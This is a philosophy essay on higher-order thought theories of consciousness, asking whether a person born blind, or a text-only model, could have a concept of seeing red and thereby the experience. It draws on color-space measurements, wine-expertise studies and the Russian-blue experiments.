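Berger and Brown also describe the content of these higher-order thoughts as narrow, meaning that it depends only on what is inside the thinker. They do so because Rosenthal holds that a suitable higher-order thought is enough by itself for an experience. Two people with the same higher-order thoughts would therefore have the same experience, even if their other mental states differed.

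Burge's patient shows why narrow content is a problem for borrowing. A blind woman might know only that "red" is a color word and that her neighbor's door is red. She could have an exact duplicate in a community where people use "red" for green and the neighbor's door is green. The two women would have heard the same sentences. If deference works as Burge says, one would have borrowed the concept of seeing red and the other the concept of seeing green. But because the women are alike inside, the narrow content of their thoughts would be the same. On Berger and Brown's reading, if each woman thought "I am seeing red", the difference between their borrowed concepts could not affect what it was like for them.

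The argument for narrow content has a gap. If a higher-order thought is enough for an experience, the experience doesn't depend on the first-order state, but it could still depend on other people if they help determine what the thought is about. A defender of borrowing could therefore say that the two women would have different experiences because their thoughts are about different colors. Some philosophers, including Dretske and Tye, hold that what an experience is like can depend on things outside a person's head. But they mean the properties in the environment that perception represents, and it would be much stranger if an experience depended on what the neighbors call the color of a door.

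Rocco Gennaro's version of the theory avoids narrow content differently, by making the first-order state part of the content of the higher-order thought. This doesn't help a blind person either. If she has no state of seeing red, her thought lacks that part of its content, whoever she learned the words from.

The example of the two women works only because they know so little. If they learned more about the color their communities call "red", the first would hear that it is the color of blood and lies between orange and purple, while the second would hear that it is the color of grass and lies between yellow and blue. Their internal states would then differ, and the narrow content of their thoughts could differ too. A blind person's knowledge of how red relates to other colors could therefore matter to a higher-order thought even if the borrowed part of her concept does not.

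## What concept of red does a higher-order thought need?

On Rosenthal's version of higher-order thought theory, a perception of red is conscious because of a thought that represents the perception's mental quality by its position among other qualities, such as close to orange and far from green. People can learn much about these positions from language. A blind person who knows the color circle therefore seems to have at least a rough version of the concept Rosenthal's theory requires, and a text-only model might have one too, if it can think. On some rival higher-order theories, a person doesn't need a concept of red to perceive red consciously.

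### Building a quality space

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, begins with the things people perceive rather than their experiences of them. Two stimuli are just noticeably different for a person if she can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any closer. People's answers vary from trial to trial, so researchers count her as able to tell two stimuli apart if she says they differ on a certain share of trials, such as half.

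Suppose a researcher shows a woman two identical red chips, then makes the second one more orange until she notices a difference. That chip becomes the new starting point, and the researcher repeats the process, varying hue, saturation and brightness until he reaches the limits of what she can see. The result is a map of all the colors she can distinguish. The distance between two colors is the number of steps between them. For example, if red were 30 steps from orange and 90 from blue, it would be three times as far from blue as from orange.

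Nobody would make a map this way, because it would take too long. Rosenthal accepts similarity judgments and multidimensional scaling, the method Marmor used, as a practical shortcut. But he doesn't want to base the theory on them, because he thinks such judgments often have no clear meaning. It is obvious that orange is more like red than like green, but it isn't obvious whether red is more like turquoise than like forest green.

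The map so far is of the chips' colors. But to tell two chips apart, the woman must be in a different mental state when she looks at each. Rosenthal concludes that her mental qualities form a matching map, and he identifies the mental quality of red by its place there, which corresponds to the place of red on the map of chips. The map of mental qualities shows which ones she can have, but not which one she has at a given moment. For example, a gray picture of a banana can produce the mental quality of yellow.

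The same method separates the senses. A sound is never just noticeably different from a color, so no series of just noticeable differences connects scarlet to the sound of a trumpet.

Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, connects the map to consciousness by holding that when someone is aware of a perceptual state, she is aware of it in terms of its place in the quality space. In support, he points out that people can distinguish some very similar hues when they see them side by side but not one after the other. He takes this as a sign that we are aware of qualities by comparing them. But people might do worse with successive hues because their memory of the first is imprecise, whether or not awareness is comparative.

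### A coarse map learned from language

Rosenthal argues in the 2025 paper that describing a mental quality to someone who has never had it seems impossible only if we try to describe it by itself. He thinks that comparing it with other experiences makes describing it straightforward. This is most plausible for someone who has seen every color except one. A person born blind has no color qualities to start from, so she has to learn all the colors' places together, each in relation to the others. If the concept of a quality is just the concept of its place, this shouldn't prevent her from having the concept.

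Some philosophers will say she has learned the wrong kind of concept, because no list of relations could give her the pure phenomenal concept that Chalmers describes in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*. Rosenthal replies that we understand many things best through their relations and have no reason to treat mental qualities differently.

Even if he is right, her map is much coarser than a sighted person's. Marmor's students ranked nine color names, while estimates of how many colors people can distinguish run into the millions. But language can also convey color through formulas. The CIELAB formulas are published, and anyone who can follow them can calculate an approximate distance between any two of the 16.7 million RGB codes. A blind color scientist could learn much about the fine structure of color this way, but she would have to do the calculations for each shade.

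A person born blind also knows different relations from the ones Rosenthal regards as basic. His 2025 paper identifies a quality by its relations to its immediate neighbors, the qualities a perceiver can barely tell apart from it. A blind person may know that red is closer to orange than to blue without knowing which shades are barely distinguishable from a given red. Berger and Brown instead describe the theory as holistic, so that what a quality represents depends on its relations across the whole space of qualities. On their reading, she knows some of the relations that identify red, while on Rosenthal's she knows only what follows from many small steps between neighboring shades. That still seems enough for a coarse concept, just as someone can know that Lyon is between Paris and Marseille without knowing the villages along the way.

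Rosenthal doesn't think a higher-order thought has to be as fine-grained as perception. He cites an experiment in which Diana Raffman showed people pairs of color patches that were either identical or very slightly different. When participants judged two patches to be the same, they adjusted a disk to match them. Over the course of the experiment, their settings roughly followed changes in wavelength that they had not noticed. Rosenthal concludes that they perceived differences of which they weren't aware, and that what a person is aware of corresponds to a region of the quality space, not a point. If so, a sighted person who glances at a passing car may be aware only that she is seeing something reddish. A blind person's coarse concept of red might be enough for a thought like that.

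The concept of red alone wouldn't be enough for the thoughts someone has when she looks closely at a tomato. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can always distinguish more shades of red than they have concepts for. Comparison could help them think about the other shades, since a person can think of one patch as slightly darker than the patch beside it, or closer to the yellow of a lemon than to that of a canary. A blind person understands "slightly darker than" but has no second visual state for the comparison.

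Small children seem to see red consciously, though few of them could say how the colors are related. Rosenthal's theory is therefore plausible only if a child's concept can reflect red's place among the colors without her being able to describe it. For example, she might be quicker to connect red with orange than with green. A blind adult may be able to describe these relations very well, but it is less clear whether they shape her thinking in the same way.

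The evidence on this is mixed. Connolly's blind participants did not use what they knew about fruit colors, while most of Marmor's early-blind students ranked colors without thinking of the rainbow or a color wheel.

### Swapping red and green

A place in a structure can identify a quality only if no other quality could occupy that place. The online essay *inverting qualia with group theory* suggests a simple way to test this, which is to write each color as an RGB code and consider what happens if we swap the numbers around.

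If 1 means full light and 0 means none, red is (1, 0, 0), green is (0, 1, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). Yellow is (1, 1, 0), because screens make yellow from red and green light. If we swap the first two numbers, red and green trade places, while yellow and blue stay put. The table gives the straight-line distances before and after the swap, both in this simple space and in CIELAB, again using the standard screen versions of the colors.

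| Pair | Simple space | After swap | CIELAB | After swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–yellow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 114 | 66 |
| green–yellow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66 | 114 |
| red–blue | 1.41 | 1.41 | 176 | 259 |
| green–blue | 1.41 | 1.41 | 259 | 176 |
| red–green | 1.41 | 1.41 | 171 | 171 |
| yellow–blue | 1.73 | 1.73 | 235 | 235 |

In the simple space, swapping red and green preserves every distance, so someone who knew only the distances couldn't tell which color was red and which was green. In CIELAB, which is closer to how people see, four of the six distances change. If Anna's mental qualities of red and green were swapped, she would say that screen red is more like yellow than screen green is. Most people would say the opposite, so a researcher could detect the swap.

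Rosenthal goes further in *How to think about mental qualities*, rejecting the common view that a swap between two people could be undetectable. In 2023 he argues, without giving measurements, that an undetectable swap is inconceivable and that no known sense has a symmetrical quality space. The CIELAB distances support him about this one swap, and the match between GPT-4's color ratings and people's counts against other large swaps. Neither answers Block's point that creatures much like us might have a more symmetrical color space.

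He also argues that in a symmetrical space, qualities on opposite sides would have exactly the same relations, so they would be the same quality and a perceiver couldn't tell the corresponding stimuli apart. This seems to be a mistake. In the simple space, red and green are the same distance from yellow and the same distance from blue, but they are 1.41 apart, so a perceiver with that space could easily distinguish them.

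Knut Nordby, the vision scientist who saw only with his rods, is close to a real example of someone with a symmetrical quality space. If we consider only the shades of surfaces, it was more or less a line from black to white. Reversing that line leaves the number of steps between any two shades unchanged, yet Nordby could tell black from white. Two qualities can therefore be distinct even when the distances between qualities don't determine which is which.

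Rosenthal can avoid this problem by also appealing to the stimuli. Berger and Rosenthal's *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* identifies the mental quality of a shade of red as the property that enables a person to distinguish that shade from other colors. Red and green would then have different mental qualities even in a symmetrical space. Critics will object that this rules out a swap by definition and leaves open whether red things look the same to everyone. Berger and Rosenthal reply that there is no effective way to identify a mental quality apart from the color that goes with it, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks introspection does so.

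The connection to stimuli helps a blind person, because learning the colors of a few objects she can hold would fix which place in the structure belongs to which color. A text-only model again faces the symbol grounding problem.

### Are there mental qualities at all?

Byrne argues that higher-order thoughts of this kind have nothing to represent, because mental qualities don't exist. Higher-order thought theory requires people to be readily aware of their mental qualities, so he would expect us to have words for them if they existed. Rosenthal agrees that we should have such words, and holds that "red" has two meanings, one for tomatoes and one for experiences.

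Byrne denies that "red" has the second meaning. He thinks people have to learn the philosophers' phrase "red experience" as a whole, like "red tape". Another possible example is an afterimage, the colored patch someone seems to see after staring at something bright. But it makes sense to say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato, whereas "You and a low-carb diet are both healthy" sounds odd because "healthy" changes its meaning. Byrne concludes that "red" means the same thing for afterimages and objects, and that there are no mental qualities.

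His points about language are convincing, but they don't establish his conclusion. People can be readily aware of something even if they refer to it with a phrase instead of a single word. In the phrase "what it is like to see red," for example, "red" has its ordinary meaning. Rosenthal himself said in 2025 that we describe experiences by mentioning the things we perceive when we have them.

If Byrne is right, conscious experience may not require a concept of seeing red. He thinks that what is left of Rosenthal's theory leads to a first-order theory that Dretske once held. On that theory, a perception of a tomato is conscious because it makes the perceiver aware of the tomato's color, and she doesn't need a thought about her perception. Blind people would then have no conscious experience of red because they don't perceive it, whatever concepts they have.

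### Which comes first, the concept or the experience?

Suppose a baby looks at a red ball for the first time. According to higher-order thought theory, her perception isn't conscious until she can think that she is seeing red, which requires a concept of seeing red. But if she could get that concept only by consciously seeing red, she could never have either the concept or the experience, because each would require the other first.

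Rosenthal therefore can't accept that a higher-order thought needs a phenomenal concept in Tye's sense, because people get those concepts from conscious experience. The thought has to use a concept that a person can acquire before having the conscious experience. This gives higher-order thought theorists their own reason to reject the most common argument that blind people lack the concept of seeing red.

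Rosenthal can avoid the circle because he believes that mental qualities also occur unconsciously. On this account, the baby has the mental quality of red before she has any concept of it. She can already tell the red ball from a green one, and this helps her form concepts. Berger and Brown suggest that creatures probably learn concepts by using such qualities, which must be partly inborn, to find their way around. Once the baby can think that she is seeing red, her perception of the ball can become conscious.

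Rosenthal cites masking experiments as evidence of unconscious color perception. In these experiments, a second image appears so soon after the first that people report not seeing the first. Anthony Marcel found in 1983 that people could guess the colors of masked images with more than 80 percent accuracy. Liam Norman and colleagues (2014) found that an unseen stimulus affected how people responded to a visible one if the two had the same surface color.

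Some philosophers doubt that this is unconscious perception. Byrne cites Ian Phillips, who argues that all perception is conscious. An unseen stimulus may make later processing easier without being perceived, and people with blindsight may see dimly but be cautious about saying so. If Phillips is right, Rosenthal can't use unconscious perception to avoid the circle. Even if Phillips is wrong, participants in masking experiments have usually seen colors consciously for years, so their performance doesn't show that a baby could learn color concepts from unconscious perception alone.

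People born blind and text-only models can't acquire the concept this way, because they have no mental quality of red, conscious or unconscious. If this were the only way, neither could have the concept, and the reason would have nothing to do with what seeing red is like. But Berger and Brown say only that people probably learn concepts this way. A blind person can learn the place of red from language and what a mental quality is from hearing and touch. If the concept is just a concept of that place, it shouldn't matter how she learned it. A model would have to get even the general idea of a mental quality from text.

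A defender of Rosenthal might still insist that the concept requires perceptual contact with red, because a higher-order thought must arise without conscious inference. Years of seeing red could build a direct link from the perception to the thought, and a blind person has had no chance to develop that link. Its absence would explain why she doesn't spontaneously think "I am seeing red", but it wouldn't show that she can't think it, since a person can have a concept that nothing in her surroundings prompts her to use.

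### Higher-order theories that require less

Peter Carruthers avoided the circle differently in a theory he has since abandoned for a first-order one. In this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a perception is conscious if it is available to cause a higher-order thought, even if it never does. The perception must be available to a part of the mind that understands mental states and can recognize experiences as experiences. A perception of green then also represents the experience of green, because of how that part of the mind can use it.

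The encyclopedia gives an example of how use can change what a perception represents. A device turns a video camera's output into patterns of touch on a blind person's back or tongue. Users at first feel only a tickling, but if they control the camera themselves, they eventually perceive objects moving in the space in front of them, although the kind of input has not changed.

On Carruthers's old theory, a person needs a concept of experience but doesn't need to know how green is related to blue. A blind woman already has that concept and can apply it to what she hears and touches, but she lacks a perception of green. If surgeons gave her color vision, she could presumably see green consciously as soon as the perception reached the right part of her mind.

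Higher-order theorists also discuss purely recognitional concepts of experience, which have no built-in connection to a person's other beliefs. Someone with such a concept of seeing red can wonder whether the same experience might occur without any of its usual causes. A person could have this concept without knowing how red is related to any other color, which makes it almost the opposite of Rosenthal's. Using it leads to no circularity as long as people form it from experiences that are already conscious and don't need it to make those experiences conscious.

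Vincent Picciuto proposes that the higher-order part of a conscious state is a general concept, such as the concept of experience, that quotes the perception. A perceiver can quote her perception of red without having a concept of red, just as someone can copy a Hungarian word inside quotation marks without knowing what it means. A blind person has the general concept but no perception of red for it to quote. On inner-sense theories, the higher-order state is like a perception, so it needn't involve concepts.

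The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, which Closer To Truth's *Higher-Order* lists among the higher-order theories, also requires very little. Activity in the visual parts of the brain can come from the outside world, imagination or random noise. Lau proposes that a monitoring system distinguishes between these sources, and that a perception becomes conscious when the system treats it as a reliable sign of what is there now. The system has to indicate which activity to trust, not to describe it, so it needs no concept of red or of seeing. If Lau is right, a baby could consciously see red without any concept of it, and learning the concept would not bring a blind person closer to having the experience.

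## Does learning a new concept change what an experience is like?

People who have studied wine or music often say that their experience of it has become richer. Rosenthal attributes this to the new concepts they can use in their higher-order thoughts, and says their sensory states may be the same as before. Training does seem to change experience, but the change has several other possible explanations, and no experiment has yet isolated the effect of a new concept. Rosenthal's argument also applies only to people who could already taste the wine or hear the music.

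### The wine taster's new words

A woman takes a wine course. In the first week, a young red tastes to her like red wine, perhaps a little rough. Her teacher tells her that the dry, gripping quality is called tannin and pours her wines with more and less of it. By the end of the course, she notices tannin immediately, and the same wine seems to have several distinct qualities instead of one.

Rosenthal used examples like this in the 1990s. The wine may affect the woman's tongue and nose just as it did in the first week, and so produce the same mental qualities. But she now has concepts for those qualities, so she can be aware of them in more detail. Similarly, a person who has learned what an oboe sounds like hears an oboe, while her friend hears only some woodwind instrument.

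Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought determines what an experience is like, so his theory requires this effect. If the woman's thought represents her state in finer detail, her experience must be more detailed too. Many other theories of consciousness give no reason to expect this, so a clear case of it would be evidence for Rosenthal's.

The explanation works only if the sensory state contains detail that the woman was not aware of at first. Besides Raffman's experiment with color patches, Rosenthal cites one that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people twelve letters in three rows of four. They said they had seen all the letters but could name only three or four. When a tone signaled which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, even though the tone came after the letters had disappeared. They must therefore have taken in most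 of the letters.

Rosenthal thinks they took in most of them unconsciously, while Ned Block thinks they did so consciously. If Block is right, people's experience can be richer than their reports of it. The woman's first glass might then have tasted much like her last, and the course might mainly have taught her to describe the taste.

### Practice and attention

The course also gave the woman weeks of practice, which may have changed her senses. The Brains Blog's *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?* defends this explanation. One of its main examples is a 2004 experiment by Christopher Furmanski, Denis Schluppeck and Stephen Engel, who trained people to detect very faint patterns slanted at 45 degrees. Brain scans before and after training showed that the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, responded more strongly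 after training to patterns at that angle but not at others.

The Brains Blog acknowledges that brain scans like these don't show what people experience, and that people's own accounts of becoming experts are only anecdotes, but argues that the two kinds of evidence are stronger together. The experiment also shows that practice can affect early stages of perception without teaching anyone a new concept, since the participants presumably knew what a slanted pattern was before they started.

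Alternatively, the woman may have learned what to pay attention to. According to The World of Fine Wine, wine professionals say that casual drinkers have not yet learned to distinguish a wine's qualities and attend to them. The word "tannin" may have helped her only by directing her attention to the dryness in her mouth. A teacher who said "notice how your gums feel" might have had the same effect.

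Expertise can also make people aware of less. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Be Conscious*, describe a puzzle in which people count the letter F in a passage. Skilled readers often miss some because they read past short words like "of" without noticing the letters. They have the concept of the letter F and are looking for it, so having a concept doesn't guarantee awareness of the things it applies to.

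Cleeremans and colleagues agree with Rosenthal that conscious experience depends on higher-order states. In their view, the brain learns to represent its own activity, but these representations are not conceptual. So even if the wine course changed the woman's higher-order states, the change might not have been in her concepts.

### Pine trees and a hologram

In her 2010 book *The Contents of Visual Experience*, Susanna Siegel argues that learning to recognize something changes how it looks. She compares someone's experience of looking at pine trees before and after becoming an expert at recognizing them. The experience is different afterward, but the trees might look the same as before, and the difference might come from a feeling of familiarity that accompanies seeing them.

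To rule this out, Siegel imagines that someone tells the expert that the forest in front of her has been replaced by a hologram. The expert no longer believes that she is looking at a familiar kind of tree, but the scene could look just as it did before, so that belief can't be what makes her experience different from a beginner's. Siegel also considers whether the expert might be entertaining the thought that the trees are familiar, without believing it. She replies that this would have to be an explicit thought, and that an expert's experience can differ from a beginner's without one. She concludes that the trees themselves look different to the expert.

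Robinson (2014), in *Concept Acquisition and Experiential Change*, makes two objections to Siegel's argument. The first is that Siegel set out to show that a feeling of familiarity could not explain the difference, but ruled out only beliefs and thoughts that someone entertains. A feeling of familiarity is neither, just as a man's belief that he is angrier today than he was yesterday is not his anger.

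In his second objection, Robinson allows that the feeling may involve a judgment. The expert could be judging only that the scene has a familiar look, which she can still accept after she hears about the hologram. He compares her to a woman who wonders how a bluish smudge got on the wall, then realizes that it is an afterimage. The woman was right that there was something bluish, though it wasn't on the wall.

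These objections show only that Siegel has not ruled out a feeling of familiarity as the explanation. Such a feeling seems to explain the pine tree case better than the wine case. The woman on the course says she can now taste the tannin separately from the fruit, and a general feeling that the wine is familiar would not explain why.

The same explanation could apply to a medical case that the philosopher Tim Bayne has used. People with associative visual agnosia can describe an object's shape and even draw it, but can't tell what it is by looking. The National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010) reports that Bayne considers their visual experience incomplete, because he thinks knowing what an object is changes the experience of it. But people with agnosia might see the object as others do and lack only the feeling of recognizing it.

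Even if pines look different to an expert, as Siegel concludes, this would not establish Rosenthal's theory. The difference could come from a change in the expert's higher-order thoughts or in her visual system.

Robinson also suggests that the concept may come after the change in experience. A beginner shown two spruces and a pine would probably pick the odd one out correctly, presumably because the trees already look different to her. Robinson proposes that repeated exposure leads people to pay close attention, which makes their senses more sensitive to small differences. The differences then show up in experience, and people learn words for them. On this account, the woman on the wine course could learn what "tannin" means because she had started to taste it.

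Rosenthal can reply that the beginner already has concepts like "darker" and "more pointed", which are enough for her to be aware of a difference between the trees. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because it leaves unclear what a specialist's word adds to the experience.

### Testing wine drinkers and teaching new color names

*Perceptual Learning in the Chemical Senses* cites Harry Lawless's 1984 list of reasons wine experts could do better than beginners on a tasting test. Experts may be able to detect fainter tastes and smells, tell similar ones apart, pick out a constant feature in a changing mixture, or use words more consistently. Only the last is directly about language, and an expert could use words consistently without having a different experience from anyone else.

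Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler found evidence in 1996 that tasting skill and vocabulary can develop separately. People tasted a red wine, then either described it or did something unrelated, and later tried to pick it out from among several wines. Describing the wine made recognition worse for wine drinkers without training, but not for trained experts or people who seldom drank wine. Melcher and Schooler proposed that the untrained drinkers had learned to perceive more than they could put into words. This fits Robinson's suggestion that perception can improve before people have the concepts to describe what they perceive.

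In 2010, Ke Zhou and colleagues taught people new names for shades they would ordinarily have called by the same name, such as two blues. The participants then searched for a square of one shade among squares of another. When the two shades had different new names, people found the target faster on the right side of their visual field than on the left. A control group that practiced with the same colors without learning new categories showed no such difference.

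In most people, the left half of the brain handles most language processing, and it receives signals from the right side of the visual field. So the new names may have helped people search without making the shades look more different. But *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) lists several failures to replicate the right-side advantage with ordinary color categories, which is reason for some caution about Zhou's result.

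### Two words for blue

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers have to choose between "goluboy" for lighter blues and "siniy" for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tested whether this distinction helps Russian speakers tell blues apart. The researchers analyzed results from 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers in the Boston area. Each trial showed three blue squares, and participants had to say as quickly as possible which of the bottom two was the same color as the top one. The squares stayed on the screen until participants answered, so they didn't have to remember the colors.

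The two different blues fell on opposite sides of the boundary between goluboy and siniy on some trials and on the same side on others. For English speakers, the boundary is between light and dark blue. Participants did the task once by itself, once while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and once while remembering a pattern of squares in a grid. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for the more similar pairs of blues.

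| Additional task | Russian speakers, opposite sides | Russian speakers, same side | English speakers, opposite sides | English speakers, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| remembering a pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| rehearsing a number | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two blues had different names in Russian. The advantage disappeared when they rehearsed a number, but not when they remembered a pattern. Winawer and colleagues argue that if speaking Russian had permanently sharpened people's vision at the boundary between the blues, rehearsing a number would not have removed the advantage. They think language affected the task as people did it, either by feeding back into visual processing or by influencing a later decision.

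If the result is sound, it counts against one rival to Rosenthal's explanation, namely a lasting change in the sensory state. It doesn't show that the Russian speakers' higher-order thoughts were different. They may have silently named the squares, which would help them choose faster even if the blues looked the same to them as to English speakers. The English speakers also had concepts of light and dark blue and put the boundary in almost exactly the same place, so the two groups differed in how habitually they used the distinction.

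The result may not be sound, because the Russian speakers may have been faster when the blues had different names by being less careful. On the similar pairs, with no other task, they were 87 percent accurate when the blues had different names and 93 percent accurate when they had the same name. Winawer and colleagues ran further analyses that they say rule out this explanation.

Martinovic and colleagues repeated the basic task with more trials for each pair of colors and found no advantage. Their first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 others in Scotland, using 15 of the original 20 blues. The second tested 20 Russian speakers in Moscow with darker versions of those blues. They suspect the original advantage arose because dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background. Pairs on the same side of the boundary included more very dark blues, which could have slowed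 the Russian speakers more because they were slower overall.

The failed replications considerably weaken the original finding but don't fully explain it. Martinovic and colleagues did not repeat the conditions that added a second task. The difficulty of dark blues doesn't obviously explain why rehearsing a number removed the advantage while remembering a pattern did not. Many of their participants also responded much faster than the original Russian speakers, which may have left less time for language to have an effect.

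### Words and the smallest visible differences

Rosenthal uses just noticeable differences, the smallest differences people can see, to identify mental qualities, so experiments that measure them are more relevant to his theory than response times. If learning a color category changed mental qualities, people should be able to see smaller differences at its boundary. Martinovic and colleagues report that Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner found no such improvement. Debi Roberson and colleagues also found none at the boundaries of a Korean category between green and blue. In both cases, when the differences were easier to see, people did respond faster to colors on opposite sides of a boundary.

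Some evidence suggests that language affects an earlier stage of vision. Greek also has separate words for light and dark blue, and Guillaume Thierry and colleagues (2009) measured electrical activity in people's brains as they looked at these colors. They concluded, in an abstract reprinted in Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again*, that having two words leads to greater and faster perceptual discrimination. Martinovic and colleagues are skeptical. They say studies of this kind report small effects and give researchers too much freedom in choosing which electrodes and moments to analyze. Attention can also affect even the earliest brain responses.

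The threshold experiments are the closest anyone has come to separating a change in thought from a change in perception. They suggest that color words can speed up people's judgments without changing their mental qualities, as Rosenthal measures them. His explanation of the wine taster also requires mental qualities to stay the same while something else changes. But it requires that change to affect what the experience is like, and faster judgments don't show that the experience changed.

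A better experiment would give two groups the same wines to taste and direct their attention in the same way, but teach only one group words for what they were tasting. If both groups became equally good at telling wines apart, but only the group with words described a richer experience, a change in the sensory state probably wouldn't explain the difference. But that group might only be describing the same experience better, because researchers find out what an experience is like mainly by asking people, and the answers depend on the words people have learned.

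### A wine course without a sense of smell

Rosenthal also considers what happens as concepts are taken away. Without the concept of an oboe, a listener would be aware only of hearing a woodwind. Without the concept of a woodwind, she would be aware only of hearing a sound, and without any concept of the experience, she would not be aware of it at all. He concludes that all conscious sensation depends on having some concept. This goes well beyond the evidence, because the difference between a beginner and an expert is small, and nobody has observed someone lose her last concept of hearing while her hearing stayed the same.

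Even if the argument works in reverse, it shows only that a person needs a concept to be conscious of a sensory state, not that the concept can replace the state. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn in the wine course that Sauvignon Blanc often smells of gooseberries and that oak barrels add a smell of vanilla, and she might do very well on a written exam. But nobody would expect her to start smelling gooseberries. On Rosenthal's explanation, the course helps other students by making them aware of detail already in their sensory states, and she has no states of smell.

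A woman born blind may acquire a more detailed concept of red when she learns how crimson differs from scarlet, and so may a text-only model trained on thousands of paint catalogs. But the wine argument gives no reason to think that these concepts could produce an experience of red. Showing that they could would require a separate argument, based on Rosenthal's claim that a higher-order thought is enough for an experience even when the state it is about does not exist.

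## What would follow if someone who has never seen thought "I am seeing red"?

According to Rosenthal's version of higher-order thought theory, someone who has never seen would experience red if she had the right kind of thought that she was seeing red. On a rival version, she would not, because she has no visual state for the thought to be about. Neither version implies that people born blind gain visual experience by learning about color, because this learning doesn't give them the right kind of thought.

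### The thoughts that count

Rosenthal calls a higher-order thought "suitable" if it is the kind that makes a state conscious. Lane and Liang (2008), in *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation*, list his main conditions. The person must be having the thought, not just be disposed to have it. The thought must assert that she is in the state, so it isn't enough to imagine or hope that she is in it, or to wonder whether she is. It must also seem to her that the thought did not come from inference.

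Berger points out in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States* that being told about the state isn't enough to make it conscious either. He adds that the thought has to be about oneself, since being aware of someone else's mental state doesn't make it conscious.

Suppose a woman born blind knows that ripe tomatoes are red, that red is close to orange, and that her friend Anna is looking at a tomato and seeing red. None of these thoughts is about a visual state of her own. She can also wonder what it would be like to see red, or say "I am seeing red" in a play, without asserting that she is seeing red. Suppose a neuroscientist then looks at her brain scan and tells her, mistakenly, that she is seeing red. If she believes him, she has an assertive thought about herself, but she knows she got it from him, so the theory doesn't predict that she will experience red.

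Someone who has the concept of seeing red can think "I am seeing red", but having the concept doesn't make them think it. Lane and Liang note that most blind people know they are blind and have no visual experiences to suggest otherwise, and wishful thinking doesn't change this.

Rosenthal's account of how people come to have higher-order thoughts would help explain why blind people don't have them about vision. He suggests that the thoughts begin in infancy, when a baby has to work out whether, for example, a sight and a sound come from the same object. When the answer is unclear, the baby wonders about the two sensory states and so becomes aware of them. With repetition, this awareness becomes a habit. A baby born blind has sounds and textures to match up but no sights, so she has no occasion to form the habit for vision.

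### If she did have the thought

Suppose that a stroke nevertheless caused the blind woman to think "I am seeing red", without any inference that she was aware of, and that her concept of seeing red met the theory's requirements. She would then have a targetless higher-order thought, a thought that one is in a mental state that one is not in.

Richard Brown calls Rosenthal's version of the theory non-relational because it requires only a suitable thought, not a relation between two existing states. Berger and Brown, in *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, defend this by arguing that consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to her. Just as there can appear to be an apple on the table when there isn't one, it can appear to the woman that she is seeing red when she isn't. In their view, having the experience just is having things appear to her that way.

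On this version, if the blind woman had exactly the thoughts that Anna has in front of the tomato, their experiences would be the same. That would take more than the thought "I am seeing red", because Anna's thoughts also represent her as seeing something round, at a certain distance and in a particular shade. A woman who had only that one thought would experience red with no shape or location, which is hard to imagine.

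The experience would also be of no practical use to her. Rosenthal holds that the first-order state, not the higher-order thought, determines how a person responds to things. Someone who had a visual state of red but thought she was seeing green would sincerely report green, but red would still influence her later responses. The blind woman would sincerely report seeing red but couldn't pick out a red ball.

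On the relational version, a state becomes conscious when a suitable thought accompanies it, so both the state and the thought must exist. Jonah Wilberg defended this version in 2010. According to Berger, Wilberg accepts that a person whose thought has no target would seem to herself to see red, but denies that she would consciously see anything. He treats partial mistakes differently. If a person sees a red apple but her thought represents her as seeing a green one, he holds that she consciously sees an apple but isn't conscious of seeing green.

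Berger objects that Wilberg has to reject sincere reports of experience. If someone says that she sees a red apple, we normally accept that she is having that experience without examining her visual system. Wilberg replies that people sometimes make up a story about their experience without realizing it. Berger answers that even if an unconscious theory led the person to her report, she is having the experience of seeing red as long as it seems to her that she is and she isn't aware of having theorized.

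This dispute is partly about the word "seems". If its seeming to the woman that she sees red is already an experience, Wilberg can't accept that it seems so to her and deny that she has the experience. If it is only a strong inclination to judge that she sees red, Berger still has to show that the judgment brings an experience with it. We usually trust people's reports of what they see, but that doesn't help much here, because we usually assume that the speaker can see.

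Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, describe another possibility, which they call joint determination, without committing to it. On this view, the higher-order state is something like "I am vividly seeing whatever this visual state represents". It determines how vivid the experience is, while the first-order state determines the color. If the first-order state is missing, the person has a sense of seeing a color, but no particular color. Lau and Brown suspect that we often see color this way at the edge of our vision. The blind woman would then have some sort of visual experience, but not an experience of red, however good her concept of red was. The higher-order state wouldn't need to contain that concept.

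### Block's objection

Ned Block argued in 2011 that targetless thoughts expose an incoherence in the theory. He was criticizing what he calls ambitious higher-order theories, which try to explain what experience is like, and not modest ones, which try to explain only some other kind of consciousness. Applied to the blind woman, the objection goes like this:

1. A suitable higher-order thought is enough for a person to be in a conscious state. The woman has such a thought, so she is in a conscious state.
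2. A state is conscious only if the person has a suitable thought that she is in it.
3. The woman's perception of red doesn't exist, so it can't be the conscious state.
4. Her higher-order thought does exist, but she has no further thought about it. By step 2, it isn't conscious either.
5. No other state is available, so she is in a conscious state and yet none of her states is the conscious one.

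Rosenthal rejects step 3. He says the conscious state need not exist, just as Santa Claus need not exist for a child to think of him as jolly. Lau and Brown compare such a state to a letter of complaint that you believe a colleague has written. You can think of the letter as being about a new university policy even if your colleague never wrote it. Calling the woman's missing perception conscious only means that her thought describes her as having it. Lau and Brown admit that some readers find this way of talking unacceptable.

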